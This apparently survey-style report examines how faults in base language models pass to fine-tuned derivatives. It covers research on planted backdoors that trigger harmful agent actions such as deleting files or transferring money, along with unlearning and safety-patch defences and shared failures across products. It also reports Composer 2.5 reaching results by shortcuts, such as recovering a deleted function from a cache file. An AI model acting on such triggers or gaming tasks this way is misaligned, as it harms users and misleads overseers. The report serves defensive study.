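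They ran 115 experiments with different pairs of backdoors. In 15, the known backdoor failed to take hold, so the 56% erasure rate that they report applies to the other 100. The outcomes after planting the known backdoor, before any unlearning, were:

| Outcome for the unknown backdoor | Runs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The attack worked less than 5% of the time |
| Rerouted | 19 | The attack almost never worked, but the model usually still recognised the trigger |
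| Partly preserved | 10 | In between |
| Persisted | 15 | The attack worked at least half the time |

The attacker's original action had therefore nearly stopped in 75 of the 100 runs. The name "rerouted" is somewhat misleading, because the unknown trigger set off the known backdoor's action at least half the time in only eight of those 19 runs. The experiments drew both actions from the same list of harmful ones, such as deleting files or transferring money, whereas a real defender would choose a harmless action for the known backdoor.

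In the unlearning stage, the researchers trained the model to behave properly when the known trigger appeared. In one version of this training, the model completed the user's task. Afterwards, the unknown backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. In the other version, the model first wrote that it had noticed the trigger and then declined to act on it. After this training, the unknown backdoor fell below the same 5% level in 14 of 18 runs.

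These two counts are weaker evidence for the unlearning stage than they appear. The sample overrepresented backdoors that planting the known one had already weakened or erased, so 35 of 40 is not the share of surviving backdoors that unlearning removed. The results also don't separate the effect of the known backdoor from the effect of further fine-tuning in general, which Zhan and colleagues found to be large.

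The defence worked less well when the attacker had planted several backdoors together. Planting a known backdoor then erased only 28 of 78 (36%). But when the researchers trained a model to ignore one of the attacker's own triggers, the other backdoors succeeded less than 5% of the time in 52 of 60 tests.

Unlearning may also leave part of the mechanism in place. In one model that Huang and colleagues examined after unlearning, the answers were normal again, but the middle layers still carried traces of the original trigger. In practice, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether unlearning removed the backdoor.

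### From laboratory triggers to released models

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and none of the studies investigates a confirmed attack on a released model. They show that such attacks can work, but can't establish how many released models contain a backdoor.

The laboratory rates may be too high for products that are fine-tuned much more heavily. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 clean records, while Olmo 3 Think was fine-tuned on more than two million supervised examples. Cursor's Composer 2 went through continued pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Makers of base models also filter their data. Zhang and colleagues expect some filters to catch gibberish or openly harmful text, but probably not false claims in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, which found that planted text can get through realistic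 procedures for collecting web pages.

The rates could also be too low, since current commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose steadily with model size. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only prompt leaking clearly rose with size, and Zhan and colleagues' three models show no trend. Survival can also depend on details that have little to do with the planted behaviour. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived when a known backdoor was planted, and recreated them with training examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting a known backdoor erased four of the five.

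To get better evidence, Zhang and colleagues propose that companies deliberately include harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several rates, and measure what remains at the end. This would test whether backdoors survive under real conditions, with triggers that the company knows.

A low survival rate is only partly reassuring. If a trigger works 7% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can place it in 20 tasks has a 77% chance of at least one success. For agents, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controls on what the model can do, such as running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These controls don't require anyone to know the trigger, but they offer less protection if the planted behaviour is a false answer or a subtle flaw in a program, because the model then takes no action that looks suspicious.

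## Large-scale adaptation and repair of inherited defects

Adapting a base model can take more compute than training it. Cursor reports that it used about three times as much compute to turn an existing model into its coding model, Composer 2, as the original developer used to train the existing model. If inherited defects were mainly a problem of light fine-tuning, few should remain after an adaptation this large.

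### Composer 2 and its successors

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for any one token. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large dataset of mostly code, then ran a short supervised stage on coding tasks. Finally, it used large-scale reinforcement learning in which every weight could change.

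eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president, Lee Robinson, as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training took up 85% of the compute for that model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If both figures count compute in the same way, Cursor used nearly twice as much for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the added training data as undisclosed, so nobody outside can compare token counts as Ai2's data allows for Olmo 3.

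The adaptation clearly changed what the model could do. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test. Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's setup and 73.0 in Moonshot's.

These scores do not measure inherited faults. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over two other open models by testing their coding knowledge, how well they tracked edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Its later tests included ambiguous requests, code quality and interruptions by the user. A prejudice or a backdoor could persist without affecting any of these results.

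### Why more compute need not mean more change

Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute (the calculations a training run needs) to generate attempts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and that a single final score is a noisy guide to which step went wrong. If a model makes eight attempts of 100,000 tokens each, and each attempt passes or fails, it generates 800,000 tokens, but the scores contain at most eight bits of information. Supervised training on the same text would provide 800,000 target tokens. Cursor's rewards were richer than pass or fail, but still sparse compared with the amount of text.

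The changes to the weights can also be small. After each step of reinforcement learning, Cursor sent the changed weights to the computers that generated the attempts. The changes compressed to a few gigabytes, while a full copy of the model at two bytes per weight would take about two terabytes. But those few gigabytes cover only one step, and many small steps can add up to a large change.

As in the two-weight model, what the training covers matters more than how much of it there is. Cursor rewarded correct and concise code, good coding style and clear communication. A prejudice about nationalities rarely affects whether a program passes its tests, so these rewards would rarely penalize it. Continued pretraining on code might or might not weaken the prejudice by accident.

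Heavy adaptation can also introduce new faults. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. Some required the model to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case it reconstructed a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to recover an interface. Cursor attributes this behaviour to the large-scale use of artificial tasks, so a tester should not attribute it to the base model, Kimi K2.5.

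### What LoRA and reinforcement learning leave in place

Research on forgetting measures how much of a base model's ability survives adaptation. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on programming and maths. With its usual settings, LoRA learned substantially less about the new subject but preserved more of the model's performance on other tasks. In continued pretraining on billions of tokens, LoRA still learned less than full fine-tuning, even with larger matrices that had more trainable parameters.

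The choice of learning rate explains much of this difference. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the 2024 result when each method used only the learning rate that was best for the new task. When the researchers also tried lower rates, they could always find a fully fine-tuned model that had learned more and forgotten less than the LoRA model. A developer therefore can't tell from the fine-tuning method alone how much of the base model survives.

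LoRA can also cause forgetting in its own way. Any table of weights can be broken down into directions ranked by strength. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA added strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, and that full fine-tuning did not. They changed the strength of these directions after training and found that the directions caused most of LoRA's forgetting. Intruder dimensions accumulated when a model was fine-tuned on several tasks in turn, so a model fine-tuned from an already fine-tuned model may forget more than either developer expects.

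What a model forgets depends partly on the new data. *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (2024) trained ImageNet models to recognise types of cars, flowers, aircraft and birds, one task after another. In vision transformers, smaller LoRA updates caused less forgetting, and the pictures the models forgot came from ImageNet categories related to the new tasks. This fits the inner-product relation described earlier.

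Two studies from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, even though it could have changed all of them. Rounding may account for part of this. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change when the weight is stored.

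In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answer probabilities had moved from the base model's. For example, a base model might solve a problem by method A 30% of the time, solve it by method B 1% of the time, and otherwise fail. Training that only makes correct answers more likely, in proportion to how often they already occur, produces a model that always solves the problem, using A about 97% of the time and B about 3%, at a divergence of 1.17. Training on supervised examples that all use method B also produces a model that always solves the problem, but it uses B every time, at a divergence of 4.61.

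Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Cursor's results count against this as a general rule. During Composer 2's training, both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts rose. The second score would have stayed flat if training had only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

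These studies mostly measure whether models lose useful abilities, which is an imperfect guide to whether they lose faults. For example, refusals can weaken while general knowledge hardly changes. Still, if a method keeps a model close to its base model, a developer has no reason to expect it to remove an unrelated fault.

### Further training and changing the base

Targeted data is the most direct repair when a developer knows the fault. It corrected some biases in image classifiers and almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. Cursor used a related method for Composer 2.5. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then removes the hint and trains the model towards those probabilities. The method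 corrects one step of a long attempt instead of relying on the final score, but somebody has to recognise the fault and write a useful hint. Cursor applied it to coding style and communication, but gives no separate figures for how well it worked on each behaviour.

Training more layers lets the data correct more, as Salman and colleagues found in their experiments with yellow squares. But unfreezing layers does not help if the data is unrelated to the fault, and it puts useful abilities at greater risk. A developer should therefore find suitable examples first, then try training more layers if the fault persists.

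Continued pretraining is better suited to filling gaps in knowledge. Cursor tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, by giving three versions different amounts of additional pretraining and then the same reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted Cursor's code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. The method is much weaker at repairing faults unrelated to the new text, and the backdoor in Pythia faded only slowly under it.

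A developer can also change the base model, which removes faults specific to the old base, even unidentified ones, provided that the new training data doesn't reproduce them. *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a model that Cursor had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Cursor kept selling Composer 2.5, a derivative of Kimi K2.5, alongside the new model, so customers could still be using it.

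The new model's own training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor removed that data for future models and left the benchmark out of its published comparison.

Few developers could make a change on this scale. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, and the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor (2026) describes access to SpaceX's computers as a main benefit of the purchase. Most downstream developers would instead have to pick another public base, repeat their fine-tuning and test the result again.

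### A safety patch that needs no training

If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a developer may be able to restore them by editing the weights directly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a patch that a developer makes once from a safety-trained base model and then adds to any model derived from it.

To make the patch, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and record its internal activity just before it starts to answer. They average the activity for each kind of prompt, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction v, which they calculate separately for each block of layers. For a table of weights W in that block, the patch is

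ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

Here vᵀW extracts the part of the table's output that lies along v, and λ sets the strength of the patch. Suppose the base model's table produces 3 along v for some input, and fine-tuning has reduced this to 1. With λ at 0.2, a patch made from the base adds 0.6 and brings the output to 1.6. The patch has the form of a very small LoRA, with one column in B and one row in A, so a developer can load and remove it. Finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor for models with one to two billion weights.

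Han and Takahashi tested the patch mainly on public derivatives from Hugging Face, using 15 benchmarks. The table shows the average change in score, in points out of 100. Higher is better in every column, so a negative number under "Accepting harmless requests" means the patched models refused more of them.

| Base model | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
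|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patch made every group safer on average but also made every group refuse more harmless requests. In the largest models, the losses slightly outweighed the gains when all four scores counted equally. For the small Llama models, the zero in the last column is weak evidence that the patch is harmless, because even the unmodified base scored only 16.9 on knowledge and reasoning.

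The need for a patch also varied. The small Qwen derivatives resisted harmful requests about as well as their base did. Their main fault was refusing harmless requests, where they scored 20.1 points lower than the base, and the patch made this slightly worse. The small Llama derivatives had lost an average of 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyber misuse. But these averages include the pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training. Without it, they fall to 3.1 and 0.6 points.

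Han and Takahashi compared the new patch with two others on the small Llama models. RESTA adds a set of weight differences that represents safe behaviour, and SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. Both raised resistance to harmful requests by nearly six points, compared with 8.5 for the new patch. SafetyLock lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points, while RESTA raised it by 1.6. Over all four scores, RESTA and the new patch improved the models by the same 2.3 points. A product that must answer many sensitive but legitimate questions might therefore do better with RESTA.

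The averages also don't show that the patch made some models worse overall, including three of the eight small Llama models. For one of these, Han and Takahashi recalculated v using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, which turned an average loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. A developer should test the patch on the exact model and be ready to adjust it.

The figures are rough because three language models judged the answers and agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of them. Using one judge instead of the majority could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The prompts used to find v came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, and nobody tested the patch against attacks designed to defeat it. Reversing the patch's sign would weaken refusals, so Han and Takahashi recommend controlling who can obtain it.

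### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusal training makes a model less likely to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a base model's maker could keep such knowledge out from the start. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models had much less knowledge of the subject, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

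The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing material, as an attacker with access to the weights could. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. This is plausible because an attacker can undo a refusal by making a few opening words more likely, but has to teach the content to a model that never learned the subject.

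Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example in web search results. A developer who gives a filtered model access to search therefore still needs controls on what it retrieves and answers. Further pretraining could also restore the knowledge. The test used only 300 million tokens, compared with 100 billion in Olmo 3's midtraining alone, so a developer who trains heavily on unfiltered biology papers might restore it accidentally.

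Filtering may be less effective against tendencies than against knowledge. In Tice and colleagues' models, removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining text lowered the final misalignment rate much less than adding examples of aligned behaviour did. A tendency can arise from many kinds of text, and removing the most obvious source doesn't teach the model what to do instead.

### Choosing a repair

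| Repair | What the developer must know | Main cost | Defects it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted data | The fault, and which examples would correct it | Collecting examples and testing the result | Known biases, weakened refusals and backdoors with a known effect |
| Training more layers | Which data bears on the fault | More memory, and a greater risk to useful abilities | Faults that a new last layer can't correct |
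| Continued pretraining | Which subjects the model lacks | A large dataset and much compute | Gaps in knowledge, and other faults mostly by chance |
| Changing the base | How the candidates compare on faults that matter | Repeating the fine-tuning and all the tests | Known and unknown faults specific to the old base |
| Safety patch | Which safety-trained base the model comes from | Little compute, but more refusals of harmless requests | Weakened refusals |
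| Filtering pretraining data | Which knowledge to exclude before training starts | A new pretraining run, usually by the base model's maker | Dangerous knowledge, unless a prompt or later training supplies it |

Targeted data is usually the best first choice for a fault that a developer can measure, because the same test shows whether the repair worked. Switching to a different base model makes more sense when the problem is built into the model, as with a tokenizer that splits one language into too many tokens, or when the developer no longer trusts the model's origin. Switching won't remove a fault that both base models share. If a developer suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger, they can't fully check the result of any repair in the table, so they still need to limit what the product can do.

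## Shared failures among products built on one base model

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants, and one creditworthy person applies to all ten. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject them is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the lenders all make identical errors, the chance is one in ten. In both cases the average creditworthy applicant gets one wrong rejection, so an auditor who checks each lender separately would see no difference.

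Lenders whose products share a base model fall somewhere between these extremes, because fine-tuning changes some errors and leaves others. But lenders with nothing in common can also fail the same people if some applicants are harder to judge. Suppose a fifth of applicants have unusual records, and each lender independently rejects half of them by mistake but makes no other mistakes. Each lender's error rate is still 10%, but all ten now reject one applicant in 5,120. A high rate of shared failures therefore doesn't prove that a shared base caused them.

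### How concentrated the choice of base model is

Hugging Face (2026) reports that its public hub hosted more than two million models by the end of 2025. The most common base is Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. The report's ratios imply about 58,000 derivatives of Meta's models, including 32,000 of its Llama family.

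Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so it must have had roughly 110,000 at the start of the year. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives similar totals of more than 113,000 for Qwen, 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek, another Chinese family, although it dates them to mid-2025. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba claims over 300,000 Qwen derivatives. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Hugging Face's mid-2025 total for Qwen rises above 200,000 if it includes every model tagged with Qwen's name.

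The shift to Chinese models is clearer in new derivatives than in total downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and their derivatives. The share of new derivatives built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Chinese models together had 70% in February 2026, nearly all of it from Qwen. Total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models.

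The trend over a longer period was less steady. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds, including image and speech models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell as hobbyists and online communities published their own models, but it began to rise again in 2025.

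A model family can contain more than one base model. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and a fault specific to one of them is passed on only to models derived from it. Faults that come from data or a tokenizer shared across the family can affect more models.

These figures don't measure how many people use the resulting products. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers, while an automated test may download the same model every day. A product such as Cursor's Composer 2 counts as at most one derivative, no matter how many programmers use it.

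Nobody has published a count of deployed products by base model. The best public evidence on use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models' share of its open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek led with 31.1%, followed by Xiaomi with 27.2%, so the family with the most derivatives did not have the most traffic. These figures cover only the ten busiest open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's users too narrow a group to represent the whole market. They also cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of all usage. Developers can fine-tune some closed models through the maker's service, and those derivatives don't appear on Hugging Face.

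### When a more accurate shared system lowers overall quality

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* whether this can do harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

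Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms will both choose, even though each would do better if both used human evaluators. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either ranking is worth more, on average, than the second candidate on that ranking. The second is that the firm hiring second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

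For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. The Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors, always meets both conditions. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of one firm's hire.

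| | Competitor uses an evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both use it, and each ends up with 61.9 instead of 62.1. The firm that hires second must settle for the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate evaluator would often have given it that evaluator's first choice.

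The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better. With a factor of 3, each firm would get 65.4. In an example by Kleinberg and Raghavan with normally distributed errors, the loss was about 4%. They also constructed cases in which candidates can cost more than they produce and sharing turns a positive total into a negative one. Under another standard ranking model, Plackett-Luce, sharing has no effect. With a third type of error and 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

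The model also assumes that human evaluators err independently, which is doubtful if recruiters share prejudices. Derivatives of one base model don't produce identical rankings, so a market built on them would be less uniform than the one in the model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. But these models measure welfare by the quality of the people hired, which could stay high even if every firm rejected the same good candidate.

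### Experiments with shared data and shared base models

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail the same individuals more often. They measured the share of people whom every system fails and divided it by the share expected if the errors were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, independent errors would overlap for 1% of people, so an actual overlap of 3% gives a ratio of 3.

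To test the effect of shared data, the researchers trained separate models on records such as German credit files and US census responses, for tasks such as predicting employment and health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people or each on different people drawn from the same population. Using the same people generally raised the ratio, though not in every setting, and the difference shrank as the datasets grew. Error rates were almost the same either way, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the effect.

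Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in CelebA's celebrity portraits. Some started from CLIP, and others had the same design but started from random weights. The classifiers that started from random weights had the most failures in common. Among those built on CLIP, fine-tuning with frozen features led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the full network. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the networks trained only on CelebA all learned its peculiarities, while CLIP's much broader pretraining data protected against this.

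They also adapted RoBERTa to four text classification tasks. The tasks had no individuals in common, so they measured failures for men and women as groups. Frozen-feature fine-tuning again led to the most homogeneous failures. Full-network fine-tuning and a method that changes less than 0.1% of the weights led to similar levels of homogeneity. The share of weights that two products have in common is therefore a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

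These experiments compared ways of adapting one base model, or compared models built on a base with models built without one. They support only the conclusion that heavier fine-tuning tends to make failures less alike than frozen features do. They did not compare products built on the same base with products built on different bases, which is the choice most developers face.

### People whom every deployed system fails

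Commercial systems from different companies often fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an audit of systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. The audit ran three systems on each of 11 datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. The table covers four of the datasets. Its column for independent errors is the product of the three systems' error rates.

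| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if errors were independent | All three actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion, AFNET | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| Spoken commands, DIGIT | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of reviews, YELP | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Sentiment of reviews, WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

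On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements to a single system did little for the people whom all three failed. Cases that the other two systems got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct. On WAIMAI, Amazon's system became more accurate between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that all three systems had got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that the other two already got wrong, so the number of shared failures did not change.

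Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared base models or training data caused the overlap in failures, because the companies had disclosed too little about how they built the systems. The difficulty of the cases explains part of the overlap. For pictures of faces, shared failures were more common when human labellers disagreed about the emotion, but they also occurred when nearly all the labellers agreed. For difficulty alone to produce the overlap, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average.

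People also make the same mistakes as each other. On 656 pictures of skin lesions, two dermatologists overlapped more in which diagnoses they got right and wrong than two AI models did. But the models' overlap depended on skin tone. For the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Replacing human judgement with models could therefore reduce shared failures overall but concentrate the remaining ones in one group.

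A company usually can't see whom its competitors reject, so it may not know that the people it rejects have no alternative. This is one argument for policies that address dependence on a single base model.

### Correlated errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the effect of a common origin from other causes. The study uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

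When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Stanford leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and unrelated models could choose the same one.

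A regression on the Hugging Face data gives a rough estimate of how much a common origin increases the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer. For two models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different base architectures, the rate was about 40%. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. A pair with both in common would therefore have a rate of about 54%, which is about 41 points above chance. The common origin accounts for only about a third of those 41 points. Architecture is an imperfect proxy for a shared base, since two models can have the same design without descending from the same weights.

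In one study, more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Those models are now old, but if the relationship still holds, current models may have even more errors in common, and a developer choosing between two leading base models has less variety to choose from than it appears.

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B did so on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, as one would expect from such closely related models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no public statement of a direct link between them. Such a close match is a reason to ask whether two models share a lineage, but doesn't prove that they do.

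Correlated errors also weaken tests in which one model grades another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models that were less accurate than they were, often by more when both came from the same company. A developer who uses a base model to grade its derivative could therefore miss the faults that the derivative inherited.

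The researchers also simulated hiring, with 20 language models scoring real CVs against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model with the same job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would pick the same quarter. When each firm used a different model, about 20% still got none, far more than with random rankings, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job.

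The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found jobs got firms they liked more when all firms used the same model, because a successful applicant received many offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying to many firms. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when all firms shared a model. But firms hired fewer of the best candidates with one shared model than with several. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random.

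### What a shared base makes easier

A public base model lets an attacker prepare one attack for many products, but it also lets testers find a fault once for all of them. A small company that adapts a model for a few hundred customers can't afford to look for dozens of biases and hidden triggers, but the maker of a popular base can. Outside researchers also have more reason to study a model that thousands of products depend on. Bommasani and colleagues note that improvements to a shared component have widespread benefits, as when BERT improved results across many language tasks.

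Repairs are harder to share across products than test results. Correcting the base model does not fix existing derivatives, because each has its own copy of the weights. Their developers have to learn of the correction, repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the product again. A safety patch like Han and Takahashi's is quicker to apply, but each product still needs its own test.

Spreading products across several base models also protects less than the lender calculation suggests. The makers of these models collect many of the same web pages and sometimes train on each other's outputs. A developer who chose Olmo 3 Think to avoid a fault in DeepSeek R1 or QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, could still get that fault, because Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data includes reasoning generated by those models.

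A developer who wants a second model as a safeguard should therefore compare the models' errors rather than their brands. Suppose the main model wrongly rejects 10% of applicants. One possible second model wrongly rejects 12%, including 9% whom the main model also wrongly rejects. Another wrongly rejects 14%, but only 3% are also wrongly rejected by the main model. If a person reviews every case on which the two models disagree, the more accurate second model leaves 9% of applicants wrongly rejected without review, and the less accurate one leaves 3%. The less accurate model also creates more cases to review, because it disagrees with the main model more often. Leaderboards that give every model the same questions already have the data to compare errors, and Kim and colleagues urge the people who run them to track how closely models' errors match.

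## Finding out which base a model uses and what was tested

To look for inherited faults, a downstream developer needs to know exactly which base model and version a product uses and how it has been adapted since. This chain of base models and adaptations is the model's lineage. The developer also needs to know the base's known defects and which tests were run before and after each round of fine-tuning. A regulator needs the same facts about many products at once, for example to find every product that descends from a base with a newly discovered backdoor.

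The exact version matters because close relatives can have different faults. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, tried to guess the base of a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model from its size and tokenizer. These pointed to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but DeepSeek had started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Even a correct name may not identify the version, because a publisher can replace the files under the same name. A developer can record which version they used by keeping a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if any weight changes.

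### What public model pages disclose

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's base in a field on its page. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) collected the records of all 1.92 million models on the site in August 2025. Only 29.6% listed a base, and 7.1% listed a training dataset. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no base to name, so the 70.4% without a listed base overstates how often publishers omit it.

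Publishers can give more detail in a model card, a document that describes the model and its uses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, but their quality varied widely. Cards from Meta and Google used safety-related terms more often than cards for Qwen, the most common base.

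Most cards describe abilities better than limits. In the 100 cards that *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined, more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% covered uses for which the model is unsuitable.

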